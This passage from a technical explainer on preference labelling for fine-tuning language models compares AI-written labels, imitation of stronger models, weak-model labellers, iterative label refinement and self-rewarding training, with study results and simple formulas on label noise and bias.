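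Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways.

1. In the label pipeline, the base model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO trained on its choices.
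2. In the imitation pipeline, the base model learned from GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no preference tuning.

GPT-4 therefore processed each prompt about once in either pipeline, either to label answers or to write one. Using only a small share of the prompts for SFT did little harm, because fine-tuning on 10% of them gave most of the improvement that fine-tuning on all of them would. GPT-4 also evaluated the models, using the same prompt as for labelling. It compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

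Imitation matched or beat the label pipeline for every base model, and the same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's labels raised the SFT model's win rate by 14.4 points. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it by at most 3.4 points, leaving it roughly 20 points below the win rate from imitating GPT-4, although the researchers think their limited computing budget held PPO back.

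The same objection applies to part of Lee and colleagues' experiment. Their SFT model was trained on the summaries that Reddit users had attached to their posts. These were weak, since raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 79% of the time. Training on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries might have worked as well as training on its labels, but they didn't test this. The objection is weaker for their helpfulness result in which the labeller and the initial policy were the same checkpoint. The labeller would have written the same answers as the policy, so imitating it would have taught the policy nothing. Any part of the 66% win rate that isn't due to length must therefore come from the scoring.

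Sharma and colleagues argue that replacing the human with a model in RLHF, and changing nothing else, may not make good use of the model. This claim is narrower than the one readers sometimes infer from the paper's title. They don't extend it to human labels, because people paid to write thousands of answers often write poor ones but can still recognise a good one. They also think AI labels could help when the pairs include good enough answers and the labels are accurate, or when the aim is safe behaviour rather than general skill at following instructions.

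How Sharma and colleagues paired answers may also matter. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a much weaker model, and GPT-4's answer presumably won most of the time. He and colleagues later tested an extreme case, in which an outside model's answer beat the policy's own answer in every pair. The policy averaged 15.9 across three benchmarks, slightly below the 16.9 of the SFT model it started from. It averaged 29.4 when the proportion of outside answers was the same but each side won some of the pairs. He and colleagues suspect that the policy learns to tell which model wrote an answer instead of what makes an answer good, and that DPO keeps lowering the probability of everything the policy would naturally write. The small gain that Sharma and colleagues saw from adding labels when the teacher was strong may therefore partly reflect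 how often the teacher's answer won. However, Sharma and colleagues also report that pairs with a teacher's answer worked better than pairs written by the SFT model alone.

### Labelling with open models

By 2025, developers no longer needed a closed model to label preferences. He et al. started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model already carefully fine-tuned, and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the main labeller. For each prompt, they combined four answers from the model being trained with four from other open models. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the key experiments with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the labeller and UltraFeedback's prompts.

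DPO raised the policy's average over five benchmarks from 34.0 to 43.5 when it used Llama's scores on single answers. This shows that a well-taught model can still gain substantially from preference tuning, which is evidence against the broadest reading of Sharma and colleagues. It doesn't refute them, because He and colleagues did not test a model that only imitated the best answers in the pool.

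A higher score on a labelling benchmark didn't guarantee a better policy. He and colleagues compared Llama with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a dedicated reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench against Llama's 84.0. The policy trained on Llama's labels still averaged 1.4 points higher than the one trained on Skywork's. They also cite the Tulu 3 project's finding that results varied little between language-model labellers.

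Their choice of which labelled pairs to keep had a larger effect. Pairs whose scores differed by two or three on the labeller's scale of 0 to 9 gave policies that were on average 1.3 points better than those from pairs one apart, and 5.4 points better than those from pairs four or more apart. The quality of the chosen answer mattered even more than the gap. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 beat those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. The best mix paired one of the policy's own answers with one from another model, and either could be the preferred answer. A developer who selects pairs this way will discard many of them and should budget for more labels than the training run needs. He and colleagues got their best result, 45.7, from only 14,000 pairs.

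### What else the labels carry

A reward model trained on another model's labels learns to imitate that model's preferences, including those unrelated to quality. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may then amplify the labeller's biases.

The formula for the best policy shows roughly how much training can amplify a labeller's bias. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, the labeller picks the one with a bulleted list 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of writing a list by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$. If the SFT model used lists in half of its answers, the trained policy would use them in 73% of answers at $\beta=0.1$ and 88% at $\beta=0.05$. A real policy may stop well short of this optimum. The labeller's bias is so small that a check on a thousand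 human-labelled pairs could easily miss it.

If the evaluator shares the bias, the lists will look like an improvement. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related problem, in which an evaluator scores a model too highly because a model related to the evaluator supplied the training data. In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B learned from each teacher's answers. The teachers then acted as evaluators and compared the students with one another.

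Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. For two models, the leakage score is the average, over both students, of

$$\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i},\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

If each evaluator gives its own student 60% and the other evaluator gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. A score of zero means the evaluators agree. The table shows results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two benchmarks.

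| Where the student's training data came from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The evaluator wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the evaluator's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative wrote them (GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative wrote them (GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as evaluator) | 2.8% |
| The student wrote the answers and the evaluator labelled them | 5.2% |

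In the last row, which covers AI labels, the student first learned from human-written answers, then wrote two answers to each prompt and was trained with DPO on the judgments of GPT-4o or Gemini. For two students of equal quality, a score of 23.6% would mean that each evaluator gives its own student about 62% of the wins, and 5.2% would mean about 53%. Training on labels alone thus passed on much less of the labeller's preferences than training on whole answers did. This result comes from one round of training on one small model, though, and more rounds would give the student more chances to pick up the labeller's habits.

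The effect also depends on the models. It almost disappeared between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. The score compares two evaluators without any human judgment, so it can't show which is more accurate.

Much of the preference comes from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from a baseline of 17.5% to 9.0%. The evaluators did not seem to recognise their own students, since they did little better than guessing when asked. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain identifying traces. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming questions.

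These results complicate the case made by Sharma and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to supply the labels, write the answers and evaluate the models. If whole answers cause more leakage than labels do, the GPT-4 evaluator would have favored the model that imitated GPT-4's answers, and imitation may look better in their comparison than it would have to human raters. The size of this effect can't be estimated because the two groups used different models and baselines.

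The simplest protection is to choose an evaluator from a different family than the teacher and the labeller. Where that is impossible, human labels can help correct the evaluator. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that humans had already judged, where one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 erred in that model's favour more often than against it, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores on a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but with a prompt meant to counter the bias it was 18.3.

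### When to buy labels and when to buy answers

A label from a stronger model costs far less than one from a person. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost per pair at $0.06 for GPT-4, at its 2023 price, and $0.67 for a human annotator. The GPT-4 figure includes a short chain of thought and showing the model each pair in both orders.

But a label isn't always cheaper than an answer from the same model. To judge a pair of answers in both orders, the labeller reads four answers' worth of text, while to produce an answer it writes one. If the prompts are short and the labeller gives no reasoning, a label is cheaper only when a written token costs more than four times as much as a read one. At the 2023 prices, a written token cost twice as much as a read one, so a label cost about twice as much as an answer of the same length as those being judged.

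Answers from the stronger model are a better buy than labels while it writes much better than the policy. A developer can check this on a few hundred prompts by sampling eight answers to each from the policy, picking the best, and having people or an unrelated model compare it with the stronger model's answer. If the policy's best answer rarely wins, pairs of its answers contain little worth reinforcing. If it often wins, training on labels can improve the policy more than imitating the stronger model would.

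Labels also make more sense when the goal is to stop the policy from doing something, because SFT doesn't use rejected answers and so can't directly make them less likely. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, AI labels raised the share of harmless answers from 64% to 88%, but they didn't test how much imitating PaLM 2 Large would have raised it. Labels are also useful to a developer training the strongest model available, who can't get better answers from another model. For policies used in medicine, law or employment, Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution with AI labels and would treat labels from trained human experts as the standard.

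A developer who can afford both can buy answers from the stronger model first and then labels, choosing pairs in which either answer could be preferred. Before paying for the full set of labels, it is worth using part of the budget to buy the labelling model's own answers to the same prompts and fine-tune a second model on them. If human raters don't prefer the answers of the policy trained on labels to those of the second model, the preference stage isn't worth its cost.

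## Labels from a weaker model

A developer without a stronger model can train a small model on the available human labels and use it to label the remaining data. The idea goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained large models on labels from small ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. But they worked on classification and reward modelling, where the output is a category or a number, and human labels still gave noticeably better results.

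In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) applied the idea to policies that generate answers. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Split a set of human-labelled pairs into two parts and hide the labels of the second part.
2. Fine-tune a small model on the chosen answers in the first part, then run DPO on the pairs.
3. Use the small model to score both answers in each pair of the second part, and mark the higher scorer as chosen. The score is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far DPO raised or lowered the answer's probability.
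4. Fine-tune the larger model on the answers marked as chosen, then run DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

The small model was usually OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. The policies were OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion. Tao and Li used about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and repeated the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. For comparison, they trained the same policies on the same pairs with the original human labels.

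They judged quality mainly with a "gold" reward model, a separate model built on Mistral 7B that scores each answer. The table shows average scores on the dialogues.

| Who labelled the pairs | OPT-1.3B policy | Mistral 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Tao and Li conclude that a weak labeller can match or exceed human labels, but their evidence for matching is stronger than their evidence for exceeding. When they repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment over five random splits, policies trained on weak labels averaged 4.81 and those trained on human labels averaged 4.67, but runs varied enough that chance could easily produce such a gap. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and rated the two kinds of policy about equal, though a sample that small leaves a margin of about ten points either way.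 Two other reward models also favoured the weak labels, but no people rated the answers.

Using a larger labeller had little effect. OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, trained on the same human labels, led to policies about as good as OPT-125M's, and GPT-4, which was only prompted, sometimes did worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports a similar result for trained Qwen2.5 labellers, whose average accuracy rose only from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion. Size mattered much more for the prompted labellers that Lee and colleagues tested. A prompted labeller relies on what it has already learned about human preferences, whereas a trained one is a small reward model that still needs human labels and learns from thousands of examples.

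### How a policy can exceed its labeller

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs, barely better than guessing. A policy can still learn well from such labels because the labeller only has to pick between answers, while the policy uses its own knowledge when it writes. Some of the labeller's errors also cancel out over many pairs.

Suppose a labeller is right with probability $a$ on every pair, and its errors are independent of each other and of what the answers say. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average is

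$$a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

Correct labels push the policy towards better answers and wrong labels push it back, so labels with accuracy $a$ give $2a-1$ of the push that perfect labels would give. Lee and colleagues' smallest labeller was 62.7% accurate, which gives 0.254 of the full push, and their best was 78.0% accurate, which gives 0.56.

The weaker signal still points in the right direction. Over $n$ pairs, the signal grows in proportion to $n$ and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a labeller with accuracy $a$ gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to $(2a-1)\sqrt{n}$. To keep that ratio fixed, the number of pairs must be proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$, so the 62.7% labeller needs $(0.56/0.254)^2\approx 4.9$ times as many pairs as the 78.0% one.

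| Label accuracy | Average signal, $2a-1$ | Pairs equivalent to 10,000 perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 78.0% | 0.56 | 32,000 |
| 70.0% | 0.40 | 63,000 |
| 62.7% | 0.254 | 155,000 |
| 55.0% | 0.10 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are approximate because they assume the noise per pair is the same for every labeller. They also treat the human labels as correct. If the people made random errors too, both labellers are more accurate than measured, but both signals change by the same factor, so their ratio is still five.

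Under these assumptions, a labeller that costs a fifth as much per pair would break even. A small trained model costs far less than that, so it would save money on labels if the developer has enough prompts and can afford the extra training.

### Errors that more pairs cannot fix

The calculation fails when errors follow a pattern. For example, another labeller with 62.7% accuracy might favour long answers. Suppose the better answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the rest, and the labeller is right on 95.4% of the first group but only 30% of the second. The average signal on the second group is $2(0.3)-1=-0.4$, which pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

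More pairs make this worse. The chance that most of the labels are right is about 5% with ten pairs from the second half, and almost zero with a hundred. As the data grow, the random part of the signal shrinks relative to the rest, but the −0.4 stays the same, so the policy learns more reliably to write long responses.

Patterned errors can also be less harmful than random ones. Tao and Li tested this by flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random to match OPT-125M's 60.6% accuracy. The policy trained on these labels scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the one trained on OPT-125M's labels. The gold reward model's scores suggest that this is because most of OPT-125M's errors were on pairs where the choice hardly mattered. When OPT-125M's label matched the human label, the chosen answer scored 2.27 points higher on average than the rejected one. When the labels differed, the answer that people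 preferred scored only 0.36 points higher on average, and in 44.3% of these cases the reward model gave OPT-125M's choice the higher score.

One measure of a set of preference labels is the average gap in reward-model score between the chosen and rejected answers. The gap was 1.52 points for the human labels and 1.23 for OPT-125M's, so the weaker model's labels kept about 81% of it. Randomly flipping human labels to match OPT-125M's accuracy would keep only 21%, so its labels were much more useful than their accuracy suggested. But the same reward model also judged the final policies, so any bias it shared with OPT-125M would inflate both results.

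### Weighting labels by confidence

If a labeller errs mostly on close pairs, a developer can give those pairs less weight. Afzali and colleagues do this in a method that they call confidence-weighted preference optimization. They give a small pretrained model a new last layer that outputs a single score $r$, and train it on part of the human labels with the usual reward-model loss. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair's loss is multiplied by

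$$C=2\big(\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))-0.5\big).$$

The sigmoid gives the labeller's probability $p$ that its chosen answer is better, so the weight is $2p-1$. A label with $p = 0.55$ gets a weight of 0.1, one with $p = 0.75$ gets 0.5, and one with $p = 0.95$ gets 0.9. If the labeller is well calibrated, $p$ is its accuracy on pairs of that kind. The weight then equals the factor $2a-1$ from the noise calculation, and each pair counts in proportion to the signal it probably carries.

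At the start of DPO, this weight has the same effect as a soft label of $p$, because both scale the first update by $p-0.5$. They differ later, because a weighted hard label keeps widening the gap between the two answers past the point where a soft label stops. Afzali and colleagues didn't compare the two, so it isn't clear that weighting is better than the simpler soft label.

Training this way with 20% of the human labels reportedly gave a higher win rate than standard DPO with all of them, 70.3% compared with 69.7%. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the policy with weak labels trained on fewer pairs than the one with human labels.

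However, the difference is 0.6 points from a single run, and the baseline is unstable. In another comparison on the same dataset, DPO on all the human labels scored 71.9% with OPT-1.3B and 72.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, both above 70.3%. OPT-1.3B's score with human labels on part of the data was 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. The claim is better supported at 30% of the labels, where weighting did better in seven of eight comparisons across two pairs of models and four sets of data, all except OPT-1.3B on the combined helpful and harmless data (69.9% against 71.9%).

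The measure may also favour the weak labels. Each policy started from an SFT model trained on the answers that its own labeller had chosen. If the researchers compared each policy with its own SFT model, a poorer SFT model would have been easier to beat. They also had GPT-4 compare policies with the SFT baseline, and weighting still scored higher on average than human labels, with 56.3% against 53.1% for OPT-13B and 83.1% against 77.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

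Afzali and colleagues weighted the weak labels but not the human ones, so their result could mean that the weak labels are good, or that ambiguous pairs are bad for training whoever labels them. Training on human labels weighted by the small model would help separate these explanations, and this is a more important missing control. If it did best, the small model would be more useful for weighting pairs than for labelling them.

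Their comparison with Tao and Li's method also changes both the labeller and the weighting. On the combined helpful and harmless data, an OPT-125M labeller trained in Tao and Li's way was only 52.1% accurate, against 63.8% for one with the new last layer, so part of the improvement came from better labels. A cleaner test kept the same labeller and replaced the weight $2p-1$ with $p$, which never falls below a half and so treats all pairs more alike. The average for the Qwen models dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%, which suggests that the weighting helps.

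Weighting can't catch errors that the labeller makes confidently. Afzali and colleagues corrupted some of the human labels so that harmful answers looked preferred, then trained the labeller on them. As the corrupted share rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted policy's score on harmless prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

The method also did badly when the labeller had to judge the policy's own new answers during training. On the dialogues, a Qwen2.5-3B policy reached 55.1% this way, compared with 85.3% with a public reward model as the labeller. On summaries it reached 46.2%, so it did worse than its own starting point. The public reward model also had about half a billion parameters, so the small labeller's size can't explain the failure. The small labeller was trained on pairs from a fixed dataset, and the policy's answers looked different from those. Anyone planning several rounds would have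 to keep retraining such a labeller on fresh human labels.

### When the SFT answers are unreliable too

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. In each experiment, a smaller model wrote the SFT answers for a larger one and labelled its preference pairs. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries, and a mix of ordinary and unsafe instructions. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

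After SFT on the small model's answers, the larger model consistently outperformed the small model, though it did worse than it would have with correct answers. DPO on the small model's labels then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the policy worse, even with selection by confidence. Ye and colleagues had kept only the 15% of comparisons about which the labeller was most confident, which raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 32% to 36% after one round.

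DPO did improve the same SFT model when the labels came from an oracle that checked answers against the truth, so weak SFT answers alone didn't stop it from working. The problem was that training needed two opposite settings of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. The policy had learned the small model's mistakes, and unlearning them required large changes and therefore a low $\beta$. But a low $\beta$ also lets the policy learn the errors in the labels, and Ye and colleagues saw over-optimization when they tried it. Lower values were consistently better with oracle labels, but with unreliable labels only a narrow range of high values gave any gain, and those values kept the policy too close to its flawed starting point.

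They therefore used the comparisons to correct the SFT data instead, a procedure they call iterative label refinement (the "labels" are the SFT answers). Each round goes as follows.

1. Split the SFT data into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half that it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it has seen.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing one.
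4. Replace the existing answer where the new one wins, but change at most 15% of the data per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the corrected data.

Training restarts from the pretrained model each round, so the policy can change a great deal without a KL penalty. If the labeller wrongly prefers a worse answer, that one answer enters the data, and a later round can replace it. In DPO, the same mistake pushes the policy towards whatever feature misled the labeller. Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models, but replacing answers without comparing them first made the policy worse.

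Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with human workers under time pressure. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as a forest that isn't on any map, and another later replaced that answer with the model's correct one. GPT-4o judged that refinement kept improving the policy over two rounds, while DPO with a low $\beta$ improved it quickly and then levelled off. This resembled the earlier experiments with poor SFT answers but good comparisons, probably because even a rushed worker can tell which of two everyday answers is better.

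These findings and Tao and Li's can both be true, because the studies differed in their tasks, pairs and evaluators. In mathematics, a labeller that can't solve a type of problem will tend to misjudge every answer to it, so its errors don't cancel out. In casual dialogue, the two responses in many disputed pairs are close in quality, so errors matter little. Tao and Li's labeller was trained on the same kind of pairs that it later labelled. Ye and colleagues' labeller was trained to distinguish correct answers from a small model's attempts, and then had to judge a larger model's answers, much as in the failed test by Afzali and colleagues. A reward model used as the evaluator may also miss mistakes that would count as wrong on a mathematics test.

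A developer with a weak labeller should therefore test it on the current policy's answers before running DPO. If the labeller does poorly on them and the SFT answers are doubtful too, refinement is a better use of its labels. However, each round of refinement requires three fine-tuning runs. Ye and colleagues compared refinement only with DPO, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might do better than DPO did.

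### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A developer may not need a labeller if one model is known to be better than another. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even when both are worse than what it already writes. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, trained two Llama models on the remaining answers, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

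| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the two models to imitate the weak answers made both worse, but training them to prefer those answers to even weaker ones made both slightly better. This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so faults they share largely cancel. The policy learns the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and it can move further in that direction than either answer.

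A toy experiment shows how far preference tuning can push a model past the examples it is trained on. Llama 3.2 3B normally used 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model learned to use more headings from the three-over-two pairs, but nothing in them indicated when to stop.

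Differences in general quality had much smaller effects. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was labeled as preferred.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the full recipe for Tulu 3 8B. The original recipe used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Their version kept the same SFT model and prompts but needed no labeller, because it always marked Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected. They report that the resulting model matched Tulu 3 over eleven benchmarks, and that generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

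In their analysis, Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answer only has to be roughly as good as the policy's own. Above that level, the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers mattered most. Starting from the same SFT model, He and colleagues found instead that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap, and that very wide gaps were harmful. Some of their low-scoring chosen answers may have fallen below the level Geng and colleagues describe, which would explain part of the disagreement. They also measured the gap using a labeller's scores for individual pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues relied on the difference between whole models.

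Labeling the larger model's answer as the preferred one has the same weakness as any other label that follows a pattern. The larger model's answers may also be longer or more heavily formatted, and the policy will learn those differences along with the useful ones. Before training, a developer should have people compare a few hundred of the pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer, and check how often the preferred answer is the longer one.

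## Labels from the model being trained

The policy can also label its own answers. Lee and colleagues tried this by scoring the policy's answers with a frozen copy of its starting checkpoint. In self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues used one model as both policy and labeller, so each round of training changes both. They hoped the model would become a better judge as it became better at answering, and so give itself better labels in every round.

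### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and trained it as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 prompts with human answers and on 1,630 examples of judging an answer. Call the result M1.
2. Have a separate chat model write new prompts in the style of a few examples.
3. Have M1 write four answers to each new prompt.
4. Have M1 score each answer three times on the additive five-point rubric, and average the three scores.
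5. Mark the answer with the highest average as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. If all four averages are equal, drop the prompt.
6. Run DPO on the pairs to get M2.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with M2 in place of M1 to get M3.

The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. It has rankings but no written verdicts, so the researchers had to create the judging examples. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 only on the 3,200 answers, used it to generate justifications and scores, and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often.

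Without these examples, the model's scores converged on 4 and most prompts ended in ties. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models performed far worse than M2 and M3.

Suppose M1 writes four answers to one prompt and scores them like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

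A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. Training does not use B, C, or the size of the gap between A and D.

Dropping ties can leave most uninformative pairs in the data. Suppose the four answers are equally good, and the model gives each a 4 two-thirds of the time and a 5 otherwise. The averages will differ on about 95% of such prompts, and the winner will be random. Requiring a minimum gap between the two averages would remove many of these pairs, but the developer would then need more prompts.

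The method depends on the rejected answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only the 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the SFT data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, so it had not improved.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

The SFT baseline in the table is Llama 2 fine-tuned on only the 3,200 answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Judging accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model labels correctly.

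| | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judging accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (no unit given) | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

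The win rate doubled over two rounds of DPO, and M3 scored higher than an early version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts, lost on 12.5%, and tied on the rest.

But M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain but report no correction for it. In Lee and colleagues' summaries, a much smaller increase in length accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement. The rubric may have encouraged longer answers because it gives points for covering the question comprehensively, although it also discourages extraneous material.

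In a small human evaluation, as in GPT-4's, later models had a larger advantage over the SFT baseline. The researchers themselves compared each model with the baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and took the majority vote of three judges. But with 50 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 points, and people tend to favour longer answers too.

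The evidence that self-training made the model a better judge of answers is weaker than it appears in the table. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of them came from training on the judging examples, before any self-training. The two rounds of DPO added the other three. The test set had 541 examples, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and chance could explain much of the three-point rise.

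From M1 to M3, scores fell on seven of nine academic benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as roughly unchanged and point out that several of these tests only check which option the model gives the highest probability, which is unlike writing a helpful answer. This difference doesn't explain the drops on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. On AlpacaEval, the model improved on a broad range of tasks, but little in mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

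### Signals that still came from outside

"Self-rewarding" describes who labelled the pairs. Several other parts of the experiment depended on people or on other models:

- People wrote the 3,200 seed answers, and human rankings decided which judging examples to keep.
- The researchers chose the rubric by testing it against human rankings.
- Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts. Meta had trained that model on more than a million human annotations.
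- Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helped to choose when to stop. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

A self-labelled loop can over-optimize its own scores. An outside model that compares checkpoints can detect this, so the round can be stopped early. Because Claude 2 was used this way, the results don't show how the loop would behave without an outside check. The source of the prompts probably matters less, since M1, M2 and M3 could all write new ones when the researchers tested them on 30 cases.

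Other work uses "self-improvement" just as loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models, outside verifiers and reward models. A developer reading a result described as self-improvement should check which of these, if any, the training used.

### When judging is easier than answering

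Nobody outside the loop labels M1's pairs, so it may seem odd that training on them could help at all. One explanation is that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that can be measured. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, and let $f[w(\hat u_f)]$ stand for the same answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own scores $\hat u_f$. The generation-verification gap is

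$$\text{gap}(f)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_f)]\big)-J(f).$$

If 50% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and 60% of the answers it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room left for improvement on each question, which here is 50 points, giving 20%.

The weighting function $w$ depends on how the developer trains. If the developer fine-tunes only on answers above a threshold, $w$ is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, $w$ is $e^{\hat u/\beta}$, the same factor as in the exact solution behind DPO. In both cases, the gap is the gain from a round of training if the policy learned the reweighted answers perfectly and nothing else changed.

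Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring an answer. The relative gap grew with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for larger judges and smaller when the answers came from larger models, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

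On the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its own answers raised its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't pick out the correct answer either. The result fits that for Llama 2 70B, whose score on the same benchmark fell during self-rewarding training.

A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but not every model benefited from filtering its own answers. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% and gained 17 points from filtering, while Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. The smaller models probably couldn't do the reasoning needed to check a grid, so a task that is easier to check than to solve may still be hard for a particular model to judge.

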